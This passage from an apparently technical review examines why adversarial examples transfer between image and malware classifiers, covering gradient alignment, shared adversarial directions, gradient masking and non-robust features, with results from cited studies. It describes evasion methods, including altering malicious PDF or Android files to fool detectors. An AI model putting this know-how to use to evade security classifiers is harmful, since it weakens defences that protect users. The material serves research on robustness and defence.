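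### Rougher targets that are harder to reach

Zimmer and Karame tested the rule for defenders by varying how networks train on CIFAR-10. One of the settings was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They attacked each target in two ways, both with a budget of 8/255. The transfer attack used 10 surrogates of various architectures, and the query attack could submit up to 500 inputs to the target. For a single ResNet-18, accuracy was as follows:

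| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The measure of smoothness was the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. Lowering the learning rate increased this curvature and reduced the target's median gradient alignment with a surrogate trained at the default rate from about 0.25 to almost zero. With alignment that low, the first-order formula predicts almost no gain from a transferred attack.

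Lowering the learning rate improved accuracy under transfer attack, but defenders would rarely accept the accuracy lost elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the lowest learning rate reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 increased accuracy under transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47% and accuracy under query attack from 34% to 12%.

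The surrogates were also all trained with default settings, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if an attacker lowers the learning rate too. Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained targets resisted attacks from ordinary surrogates much better than attacks from surrogates trained the same way as the targets, and targets trained at a low learning rate might behave similarly. But matching the settings might not help, because two complex linear SVMs trained with identical settings on different digits had an alignment of only 0.14. Measuring the alignment between two networks trained at the same low rate would help show whether matching is likely to work.

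### Two meanings of smoothness

"Regularization" means different things in the classical experiments and the CIFAR-10 experiments. Demontis and colleagues varied explicit limits on a model, such as weight penalties and tree depth, and compared the sizes of the models' input gradients. Zimmer and Karame treated the learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size as implicit regularizers and focused on curvature.

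Gradient size and curvature can vary independently. With the loss −y·g(x) that Demontis and colleagues used, a linear classifier has no curvature, however large its weights are. Their complex and simple linear SVMs therefore both had zero curvature, but direct attacks fooled the complex one far more often.

Smoothness also depends on the choice of loss. The earlier linear detector has a gradient of length 5 and gives a malicious file a score of 4.9. Under the logistic loss, its curvature is 5² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label. This is about 0.18 at the file and 6.25 at the decision boundary. The same detector can therefore be perfectly smooth, fairly smooth or quite rough, depending on the loss and the input.

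For query attacks, Zimmer and Karame rely on a published bound that includes both quantities. If the loss must rise by c before the label changes, the gradient has length G and the greatest curvature is σ, an attacker needs an ℓ2 change of at least

c/G − 2σc²/G³

The first term is the distance to the boundary when the loss is linear, and curvature reduces that distance. With c = 1 and G = 2, the minimum change is 0.5 when σ = 0 and 0.375 when σ = 0.5. Smaller gradients and lower curvature can therefore each protect a target against an attacker who can query or inspect it.

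The two sets of results overlap most directly on weight decay. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments, more weight decay made small networks harder to attack directly. In Zimmer and Karame's, more weight decay tended to help against query attacks, but less helped against transfer attacks. These results are compatible because query attacks, like direct attacks, exploit the target's own loss, while transfer attacks also depend on how well the surrogate aligns with the target.

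The classical results conflict with a general rule that rougher targets resist transfer better. On digits, attacks from a simple linear SVM surrogate transferred better to the complex linear SVM than to the simple one, because the complex target's larger gradients outweighed its poorer alignment. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, lowering the learning rate removed almost all of the alignment, so larger gradients could not make up for the loss.

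Adversarial training is also a counterexample. It keeps gradients small everywhere near each training image, so they can't change much there and the loss is usually smooth. The differences that Zimmer and Karame report imply that adversarially trained networks were 86% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 69% under transfer attack and 68% under query attack. The best tuned single network scored 87%, 51% and 30%. The surrogates in this test were ordinary networks, and Awad and colleagues' results show that an attacker with an adversarially trained surrogate could do much better.

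### Defences that fail together

Regularizing many targets in the same way may make them vulnerable to the same attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested this on purifiers, which are meant to remove an attacker's changes from an image before classification. Some blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it with a network trained to reconstruct realistic images.

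The experiment placed eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. An attack that ignored the purifiers fooled these systems on an average of 16.5% of images at 4/255. Attacks crafted through another purifier, a fast three-step diffusion model, fooled them on an average of 79.5% (range 58.0% to 96.2%). The paper's headline figure of 80.4% also includes the classifier without a purifier.

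This shows that keeping the choice of purifier secret offers little protection when the attacker has a copy of the target's exact classifier. An attacker who also had to train a surrogate classifier would probably do worse. The purifiers caused errors on about 7% of images even without an attack, which accounts for a small part of the 79.5%.

Attacks made with simple blurring as the surrogate purifier worked almost perfectly against blurring, but fooled four of the five diffusion purifiers on at most 16.2% of images. Attacks made with the diffusion surrogate worked against both kinds. Similarly, with adversarial training, attacks made through the more robust model transferred to the less robust one much better than the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the target uses should therefore choose a strong one as the surrogate.

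Attacks transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. At 4/255, direct attacks on four of them succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of images, and transferred attacks on 1.4% to 13.6%, averaging 5.8%. The transferred attacks kept about 10% to 32% of the direct attack's success rate. They failed on most images where a direct attack succeeded, although *Shared Vulnerabilities* warns that breaching one defence could expose its whole family.

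The strongest transfer came in tests of systems that answer questions about images, which shared a language model but used different image encoders. Attacks made using FARE, an adversarially trained encoder, fooled the system using SimCLIP, another such encoder, on 11.6% of images, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Attacks made using the ordinary encoder CLIP fooled neither system on any image. FARE and SimCLIP have the same architecture and similar training methods, so this is closer to a test of two versions of one defence than of two independent defences.

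### Training models to disagree

If aligned gradients help attacks transfer, a defender could train models whose gradients point in different directions. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) did this with four small filters, each of which slightly changes an image before it reaches a fixed, pretrained classifier. The system chooses among the filters at random.

The filters' training rewards correct labels on both unaltered images and images crafted to attack the classifier directly. It also penalizes alignment in how the filters respond to small changes in the image and in how those changes affect the classifier's scores after filtering. Both penalties use the squared cosine, so gradients in opposite directions also count as aligned. This makes sense because an attacker could reverse the step.

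The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images at 4/255. The informed attacker knows about the filters and averages the gradient over many random choices of them, while the uninformed attacker knows only the classifier.

| Training | ResNet-v2, uninformed | ResNet-v2, informed | ViT-B/16, uninformed | ViT-B/16, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment penalties | 75.7% | 3.7% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
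| Penalty on the filters | 77.2% | 39.8% | 75.3% | 40.1% |
| Penalty on the scores | 76.4% | 47.6% | 76.5% | 49.7% |
| Both penalties | 76.2% | 53.8% | 74.7% | 56.7% |

The penalties made a large difference against the informed attacker but almost none against the uninformed one, who in effect uses the unfiltered classifier as a surrogate. The penalties therefore appear to help by making the filters harder to attack together. These results don't show that they make the whole system harder to attack through a surrogate.

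Stronger transfer methods also lowered accuracy further. With both penalties, the ResNet-v2 system was 84.7% accurate on unaltered images, 76.2% under the uninformed projected gradient descent attack, and 53.4% under VMI-FGSM, which had the same access.

Guesmi and Shafique's theory is weaker than their measurements. Under their bound, an attack's chance of transferring between filters is at most proportional to the squared cosine. This bound is zero at right angles, whereas the TRS bounds still allow some attacks to succeed. The first-order gain also falls in proportion to the cosine, which shrinks more slowly than its square.

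They also checked whether the defence was masking its gradients, which would make attacks look weaker than they are. They compared the slope predicted by the computed gradient along random directions with the measured change in the loss, and the two typically differed by 0.005 to 0.008. But the median gradient had a length of only 1.67, and an image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has about 150,000 values. The slope along a random direction is therefore typically about 1.67/√150,000, or 0.004, so the disagreement was at least as large as the slope. The check can't rule out masked gradients, and independent attacks would be better evidence.

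Zimmer and Karame found a simpler way to make models disagree by training each member of an ensemble on a separate part of the data. At the default learning rate, seven networks trained this way were 63% accurate under the CIFAR-10 transfer attack, compared with 0% for seven networks each trained on the full data. Splitting the data lowered the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to 86% but barely changed its accuracy under query attack, which was 41% compared with 40%.

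Penalising only alignment gave Yang and colleagues' MNIST ensembles no protection. This result isn't directly comparable with the DRIFT result, because their attacker knew the whole ensemble and their training didn't include adversarial examples of the kind used for the DRIFT filters.

### How much the test settings matter

Wang and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks and that some published methods don't beat established baselines. In their comparison, three methods that the review lists after MI-FGSM had lower average success rates than it did. A study that uses only a weak attack can underestimate how well attacks transfer from a surrogate, and one that improves both the surrogate and the attack can't separate their contributions.

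The choice of attack can easily hide the effect of regularization. With the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacks Wang and colleagues compared fooled a Swin transformer on 15.7% to 70.9% of images. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training improved the surrogates' average results on ordinary targets by only 6 points. They used the MIG attack, which did worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison than the newer GRA attack, so a better attack through an ordinary surrogate might make up the difference.

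The benchmark's average success rates also include attacks on the surrogate itself, where most methods succeed almost every time. With those attacks included, I-FGSM, which takes repeated gradient steps, appears only slightly worse than the single-step FGSM, at 27.7% compared with 30.3%. Without them, the averages are 21.7% and 28.7%, so the gap in transfer is almost three times as large.

Errors that a defended target makes even on unaltered images can also distort comparisons. In the same comparison, one adversarially trained target misclassified between 39.7% and 49.7% of images, depending on the attack. Awad and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 misclassified 39.4% of unaltered ImageNet images. The two networks and image sets differ, but the first target could have made a large part of its errors without any attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities* avoids much of this problem in its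 classifier tests by using only images that every model classified correctly before the attack.

The perturbation budget affects the results even more. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reran seven attack methods with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The best one, OPS, fooled three other ordinary networks on 71.9% of images at a budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, it succeeded on 11.7% at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255.

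## Do different classifiers share the same adversarial directions?

Gradient alignment compares only the direction that raises each model's loss fastest at a given input. But an attacker can often fool a model by moving the input in many other directions. Tramèr and colleagues asked how many such directions there are and how many work on two models at once. This led them to a second explanation of transfer, based on where the models' decision boundaries lie.

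### Counting adversarial directions

An attacker whose ℓ2 budget is larger than necessary doesn't have to step straight along the gradient. If the loss is roughly linear near the input, a step raises it in proportion to the cosine of the step's angle to the gradient, and the attack works as long as that cosine is at least some value α. Every direction within about 78 degrees of the gradient works when α = 0.2, but only directions within about 26 degrees work when α = 0.9.

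The successful directions therefore form a cone around the gradient, and two models' cones are more likely to overlap when they are wide. With α = 0.2 for both models, the cones overlap if the two gradients are within about 157 degrees of each other. With α = 0.9, the gradients must be within about 52 degrees.

Tramèr and colleagues call this region the adversarial subspace. They measure its size by counting successful directions that are all at right angles to one another, using a lemma. If g is a gradient in d dimensions, the largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that can each have a cosine of at least α with g is

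k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

For α = 0.2, 1/α² is 25, so there are 25 such directions if the input has at least 25 features. There can't be more, because the squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, and each direction contributes at least 0.04. To get all 25, the attacker chooses 25 orthogonal unit directions whose sum points along g, so that each has a cosine of 1/√25 = 0.2 with g.

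The value of α depends on how much the loss must rise to change the label. Call this gain γ. Setting the first-order gain at that cosine, εα‖∇ℓ‖₂, equal to γ gives

α = γ / (ε‖∇ℓ‖₂)

With γ = 5, ε = 5 and a gradient of length 5, the cosine α is 0.2. Tramèr and colleagues print the ratio for α upside down, which would give 5, but a cosine can't exceed 1. The number of directions shrinks as the required gain grows, because a larger gain leaves less room to deviate from the gradient, though they describe the number as growing.

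For a linear model, γ/‖∇ℓ‖₂ is the input's distance from the boundary, so the number of adversarial directions is about (ε / distance)², up to the number of features. An input one unit from the boundary has 25 directions at a budget of ε = 5 and 6 at ε = 2.5, so a count is hard to interpret without the budget.

### Directions that two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues used this construction on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 5, which is large enough to make some digits ambiguous. They didn't know the required gain, so they tried several values of γ and kept the one that produced the most misclassified points. One experiment used two fully connected networks, with the shallower one as the surrogate, and the other used two convolutional networks. The table gives averages per input for the directions, and its last two columns give the share of random points in the region they span that fooled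 each model.

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random points, surrogate | Random points, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

More than half of the surrogate's directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about 15% did between the convolutional ones. Even so, random points in the region fooled the convolutional target 63% of the time. The geometry of the cone suggests that this is because a mixture of directions has much more margin for error than any single direction. If 25 orthogonal directions each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, mixing them equally gives the gradient itself, and mixing them with random positive weights typically gives a cosine of about 0.8. The weights must be positive because, to first order,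 a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

The average counts probably also depend heavily on a few inputs. The most vulnerable digits had over 200 adversarial directions, and under the formula for linear models they would be only about 0.35 from the boundary.

The results also depend on the search method. On the fully connected surrogate, Tramèr and colleagues tried another method that searched only the region around each input where the network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 directions per input, of which an average of 0.45 transferred. For 70% of inputs, none transferred.

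They also tested two networks on the Drebin Android data, reduced to 1,000 features. They sorted the most influential features into separate groups of at most 10 and flipped one group at a time. These changes are orthogonal because no two share a feature. On average, 42 groups fooled the surrogate and 22 of these also fooled the target, while flipping 10 random features caused no more errors than usual. However, they did not check that the altered apps would still work.

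The reported number of independent directions for MNIST may also be too high, because Tramèr and colleagues clip pixels to the valid range after changing them. For example, the changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) to a pair of pixels are orthogonal. But if the second pixel is already black, it can't get darker, so clipping turns the second change into (1, 0), which is only 45 degrees from the first. Most of an MNIST image is black, so clipping can affect many pixels this way.

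Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoided this problem by searching for changes that were both orthogonal and within the valid pixel range. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, starting with the one in which the boundary was nearest. A change of ℓ2 length 0.25 in the first direction lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.25% to 1.91%, and a change of the same length in the tenth direction lowered it to 10.48%. The boundary was therefore close to the images in many independent directions, which supports the idea of a large adversarial region. But they studied one network at a time, so their results don't show how much of this region two networks share.

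### The gap between two boundaries

If two models share many adversarial directions, their boundaries should lie at similar distances from an input. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, using each as both surrogate and target. They measured distances from each test input along three kinds of direction:

- The legitimate direction points towards the nearest test input of another class.
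- The adversarial direction points towards an evasion point made on the surrogate.
- The random direction points towards a random input that the surrogate assigns to another class.

A model's minimum distance in each direction was measured by moving the input in steps of 0.05 until the model's label changed. The inter-boundary distance is the absolute difference between two models' minimum distances in the same direction. On digits, for example, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 units away in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from that boundary.

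The boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs of models, and in all three directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the surrogate's boundary. The same held on the Android data and for ℓ1 distances. The Android distances are harder to interpret because the researchers measured them by letting yes-or-no features take fractional values.

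The main exception was that the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the SVM was the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their SVM scoring each digit separately. As in the earlier MNIST experiments, the attack ignored the other digits' scores, so it may have picked poor directions.

These measurements record only the first point where the label changes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, moved one ImageNet photograph along the gradient of one network, VGG-16, and checked how another, ResNet-152, labelled it. The label went from right to wrong and back again more than once before it stayed wrong. An attacker who moves an image past the target's boundary can therefore end up where the target labels it correctly again.

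### Gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the gap between the boundaries when the surrogate was an ordinary network and the target was adversarially trained. The average gap in the adversarial direction rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The surrogate's boundary was still 1.64 from the input on average, so crossing both boundaries would take a change of about 2.27, less than half the budget of 5.

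They conclude that the defence barely moved the boundary and mostly damaged the gradients that a direct attack relies on, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a digit classifier rounds each pixel to one of 16 evenly spaced brightness levels before computing its score. Most very small changes to the image don't change the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and a direct attack can't use it to choose a change. But the rounding shifts each pixel by at most 1/30 of the full range, so the boundary is in nearly the same place. An attacker can train a surrogate without the rounding, use its gradient to alter an image, and submit that image to the original classifier.

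Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list several ways to mask gradients, including using operations with no useful derivative, adding randomness and making gradients shrink to zero. They note that several defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on masking, and that researchers bypassed them shortly after the acceptance decisions.

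Gradient masking also distorts counts of adversarial directions when the search starts from the gradient. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched for up to 100 orthogonal adversarial directions for each of 500 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary Inception v3 network had more than 50 for 30% of the images. On an adversarially trained version, with perturbation budgets of at least 10 intensity levels per pixel, the search found no direction aligned with the gradient for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others. The search may find no directions on a masked model only because the gradient is a poor starting point.

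However, adversarial training can do more than mask gradients. Paiton and colleagues tested two networks on images changed by a length of 0.5 in the nearest direction they found. The adversarially trained network was still 65.4% accurate, while the ordinary network was wrong on every image. In the tenth direction, the adversarially trained network was 87.2% accurate, close to its 90.83% on unaltered images. If these searches found nearly the shortest changes, the training had moved the boundary farther from the images and left fewer directions in which it was close. The small shift that Tramèr and colleagues measured on digits may therefore not apply to later versions of the defence.

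### Do two models make the same mistake?

Two models can both misclassify an altered input but give it different labels. Liu and colleagues compared the labels that five ImageNet networks gave to images made to fool VGG-16. When both networks in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong label between 12.82% and 40.00% of the time, depending on the pair. The highest rate was for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which have similar architectures.

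Comparing two networks' mistakes on randomly altered images would give a fairer baseline for their agreement than assuming that all 999 wrong labels are equally likely, which puts it at about 0.1%. That figure is too low because a network is much more likely to mistake a slightly altered photograph of one dog breed for another breed than for a bridge.

The agreement also seems to weaken with distance from the original image. In a plane through one photograph of an anemone fish, the first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets. Farther out, the networks' labels differed, even among the ResNets.

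This helps explain why it is much harder to transfer a chosen wrong label. When Liu and colleagues made images to get a chosen label from one network, that network gave the label every time, but the other four gave it at most 4% of the time. When they used four networks together to make the images, the fifth gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, though the changes to the images were larger. An attack that has to work on several surrogates is more likely to find a region where an unseen target also gives the chosen label.

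Most transfer rates don't measure whether two models give an adversarial example the same wrong label. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), many studies count any wrong label as a success and don't examine which one the target model gave. Their results are evidence that the models' regions for the correct class end in similar places, but not that the models predict the same class beyond those boundaries.

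### Gradient alignment and boundary distance

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists similar boundaries and similar gradients as separate explanations of transfer, but the two are closely related for linear models. If the boundaries of two linear models are the same distance from an input, an attack along the surrogate's gradient crosses the target's boundary when their gradient alignment R is at least α. For example, if α = 0.2, an attack with an alignment of 0.1 doesn't cross the target's boundary.

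Yet the two models share adversarial directions, such as the halfway step that the TRS bounds allow. At α = 0.2, they share such directions until R falls below −0.92. Alignment therefore predicts whether an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient will succeed, while the overlap shows whether any single change could fool both models.

This distinction matters for defences that reduce alignment in order to reduce overlap. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) uses alignment as a proxy for the overlap between two models' adversarial subspaces and trains ensembles to reduce that alignment. For two models, its ideal is a cosine of −1 between their gradients. Gradients at right angles would leave much overlap if the budget were large compared with the distance to the boundary.

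Liu and colleagues' networks seem to be a clear case where the two accounts conflict. The networks' gradients were almost at right angles, but their boundaries lined up well in the plane through the anemone fish photograph. A single step along one network's gradient made the others misclassify 75% to 93% of 100 images that all five had classified correctly. Random noise of about the same size made them misclassify 14% to 33%.

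But these changes were large, with a root-mean-square size of about 23 of the 255 intensity levels per pixel. Changes of about 1.2 to 1.6 levels fooled the surrogate on every image but fooled the other networks on at most 16% of images. If a target's boundary were as close as the surrogate's, a change about 19 times longer than needed to fool the surrogate would reach the target's boundary with a cosine of only about 0.05. Cosines near zero may therefore be large enough to explain transfer at this size, even under the first-order formula. The drawing of aligned boundaries is also weak evidence by itself, since it covers one photograph and one plane.

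Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information*, tested whether gradients agree more near the boundary than at the original image. They moved each image in random directions to points near the boundary of the surrogate, Inception v3, then averaged the surrogate's gradients at 20 such points. The table gives distances to the target's boundary, measured as the largest change to any pixel.

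| Target | Cosine, original image | Cosine, boundary points | Distance, original gradient | Distance, averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 39.64 | 21.17 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained to resist transfer | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | 54.73 | 41.60 |

The cosines stayed very small, but the distance to Inception v4's boundary fell by almost half. Averaging probably accounts for part of the improvement, because a single boundary point raised the cosine only from 0.016 to 0.018. Still, a small difference in cosine can accompany a large difference in the distance an attack must travel to reach the target's boundary. Adding the boundary gradients to the MI-FGSM attack raised its success rate against Inception v4 from 50.6% to 88.9%.

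Gradients can also agree near the input even when the boundaries differ farther away. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) used a student network, trained to imitate other networks, as a surrogate. Single-step attacks on the student transferred well, but this advantage disappeared with projected gradient descent, which moves farther from the original input. Plots suggested that the student had learned the other networks' boundaries near the input but not farther away.

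The two accounts' predictions differ most under gradient masking. A masked target's gradient may be zero or point in an arbitrary direction, so its alignment with any surrogate's gradient is undefined or close to zero, and the first-order formula predicts that attacks will not transfer. But if masking has not moved the decision boundary, the inter-boundary distance predicts that they will, as it did for the adversarially trained digit network.

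Researchers can also measure inter-boundary distance for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, because the measurement requires only predicted labels. An attacker who can query the target could measure the distance along one chosen direction, which would take 100 queries per image with steps of 0.05 up to a distance of 5.

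## Why do separate classifiers learn the same weaknesses, and when do they not?

Gradient alignment and boundary distance measure how similar two classifiers are, but they don't explain why separately trained classifiers end up similar. The cause could be the data, if every good classifier for a task has to rely on the same patterns. It could also be that most researchers use a few related architectures and train them in much the same way. A defender who switches to a different type of classifier gains little if the cause is the data, but could gain a lot if it is the architecture.

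### Similar weights from different samples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that neural networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. A training method that generalises should find roughly the same weights from different samples, and when two linear classifiers have similar weights, the same changes to an input fool both. Goodfellow later illustrated this with two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s.

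Good generalisation doesn't guarantee this, as Demontis and colleagues showed with two weakly regularized SVMs that were poorly aligned. The argument therefore also depends on regularization, or on enough data to have the same effect.

To test whether networks resemble linear models, Goodfellow and colleagues made evasion points on a deep maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. They then tested the points that fooled this network on softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes, and on an RBF network.

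| Model | Gave the maxout network's wrong label | Gave that label when also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 65% of the points fooled softmax regression and about 29% fooled the RBF network. The linear model was much closer to the maxout network, as the hypothesis predicts. But the RBF network also agreed with the maxout network on more than half of their shared errors, far above the 11% expected if all nine wrong digits were equally likely. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network has a strong linear component too. Alternatively, some digits may be common wrong answers for any model. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the errors that models share.

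### Attacking with only the class averages

If the data determine the weakness, an attacker may not need a surrogate at all. Tramèr and colleagues tested an attack that uses only the average input of each class. It moves every input along the line between the two averages, towards the other class:

r = −ε · y · δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = ½ (average of class +1 − average of class −1)

Suppose malicious PDF files average three scripts and one comment, while legitimate ones average one script and three comments. Then δ is (1, −1), and the attacker can modify a malicious file by removing scripts and adding comments in equal amounts, without training anything.

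This should fool a linear classifier whose weights point roughly along δ. To extend the result to other models, Tramèr and colleagues treat a classifier as a linear one applied to internal features, f(x) = w·φ(x) + b. In a neural network, φ is everything except the last layer. Their theorem guarantees that the shifted inputs fool the classifier with non-zero probability under two conditions:

- The weights w point sufficiently along the line between the class averages of the internal features. The cosine between them, Δ, must be much larger than the classifier's error rate.
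- Shifting the input moves its internal features mostly along that same line. On average, they must move towards the other class by at least half the distance between the averages, plus (1 − Δ)/Δ times any sideways movement.

Each unit of sideways movement requires an extra unit of movement towards the other class when Δ = 0.5, but only a quarter of a unit when Δ = 0.8. A linear classifier has no sideways movement because its internal features are the inputs themselves, so ε only has to reach half the distance between the class averages.

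The theorem's "non-zero probability" could mean one input in a million, so the experiments are more informative. Tramèr and colleagues shifted MNIST's 3s and 7s with an ℓ2 budget of 4. Some of the shifted images showed faint traces of the other digit but were still easy to read.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, shifted images | Δ | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | yes |
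| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | yes |
| Neural network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | no |

The convolutional network had the highest Δ, but its internal features didn't move far enough in the right direction. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, whose conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Every linear or quadratic model that failed the first condition had low accuracy, and the quadratic features satisfy the second condition regardless of the weights. Any accurate linear classifier for this task will therefore share a weakness with any accurate quadratic one. This is the clearest case in which the data cause transfer.

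The attack also worked on the Drebin Android data, where the average of all malicious apps is probably not a possible app. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

### Two fragile models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which two models receive the same inputs and are both easy to fool, but attacks don't transfer between them:

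1. They trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can give weight to products of pixels, on the 3s and 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4 transferred more than 60% of the time.
2. They allowed pixels to have negative values and altered two pixels in the centre of every image. In a 3, the two pixels have opposite signs. In a 7, they have the same sign.
3. They retrained both models on the altered images and attacked each of them.

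If the altered pixels have size 1, they are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in a 3, and (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in a 7. A linear model adds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to its score. This sum has opposite values for the two patterns of each digit, so no weights separate the digits. But the product x₁x₂ is −1 for every 3 and 1 for every 7, which gives the quadratic model a perfect predictor. This rule is known as XOR.

The linear model still relies on the digit's shape, and an ordinary gradient attack fools it. Changing the sign of one central pixel fools the quadratic model. (Tramèr and colleagues describe flipping both signs, but that would leave their product unchanged.) Neither attack fools the other model, so an attacker has to combine them to fool both.

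The class-average attack should also fail against this quadratic model if both patterns are equally common in each class. The two central pixels then average zero for 3s and for 7s, so the attack never changes them.

This example disproves the claim that attacks must transfer between any two accurate but fragile models for the same task. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. The example also shows that the data and the model can't be entirely separate explanations, because the data contain two predictive patterns and the type of model determines which one it uses.

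### Patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real images also contain highly predictive patterns that people can't perceive. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the perturbation budget. Separately trained models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so an attack that reverses these features can fool all the models that rely on them.

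For example, suppose each of 100 pixels averages 0.1 in photographs of planes and −0.1 in photographs of cats, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single pixel identifies the class 54% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 100 does so 84% of the time. An attacker who lowers every pixel of a plane by 0.2, a small change compared with the random variation, reduces the sum's accuracy on planes to 16%. Any classifier that learns to add up these pixels has the same weakness.

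To test whether evasion points contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a new label for each training image, and change the image slightly until the network gives it that label.
3. Train a new network on the changed images with their new labels.
4. Test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat as a dog. Under a fixed rule, a network that learned only the visible shapes would label real cats as dogs and would nearly always be wrong.

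| Training data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even with the fixed rule, the new network did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing, so the small changes must have included patterns that help classify ordinary images.

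Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the ResNet-50. This fits their explanation, but five is a small sample. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, because an architecture similar to a ResNet-50 might both learn more from these images and share the ResNet-50's weaknesses.

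Another of their experiments separates them better. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack.

### Leaks, copies and private bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes might also contain faint traces of ordinary visible features. A classifier trained on the random-label images using only ten provably robust linear features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some of the 63.3% probably comes from such traces. One trained on the fixed-rule images reached 6.81%, below chance, so the 43.7% result is better evidence for non-robust features.

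*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from unmodified images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 CIFAR-10 images that it misclassified, and trained a new network on them, using the first network's wrong predictions as labels. The new network was 49.7% accurate on the correctly labelled test set. According to Wallace, the labels contain information about the first network, so the second one partly copies it.

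In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply that a copy can be accurate only if it has learned features that generalise, which is what they claim. This reply answers the objection about the features' usefulness, but it matters less for transfer because a target usually isn't trained on a surrogate's mistakes. The experiment shows that a second network can learn the first one's non-robust features. It doesn't show that the second network would have learned them from ordinary data.

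Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made evasion points that work on only one network. His attack pushes an image towards a chosen wrong label on one ResNet-18 while keeping the correct label on ten others with different random initial weights. He then tested the points on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the fixed-rule training experiment with them.

| Attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the points |
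|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
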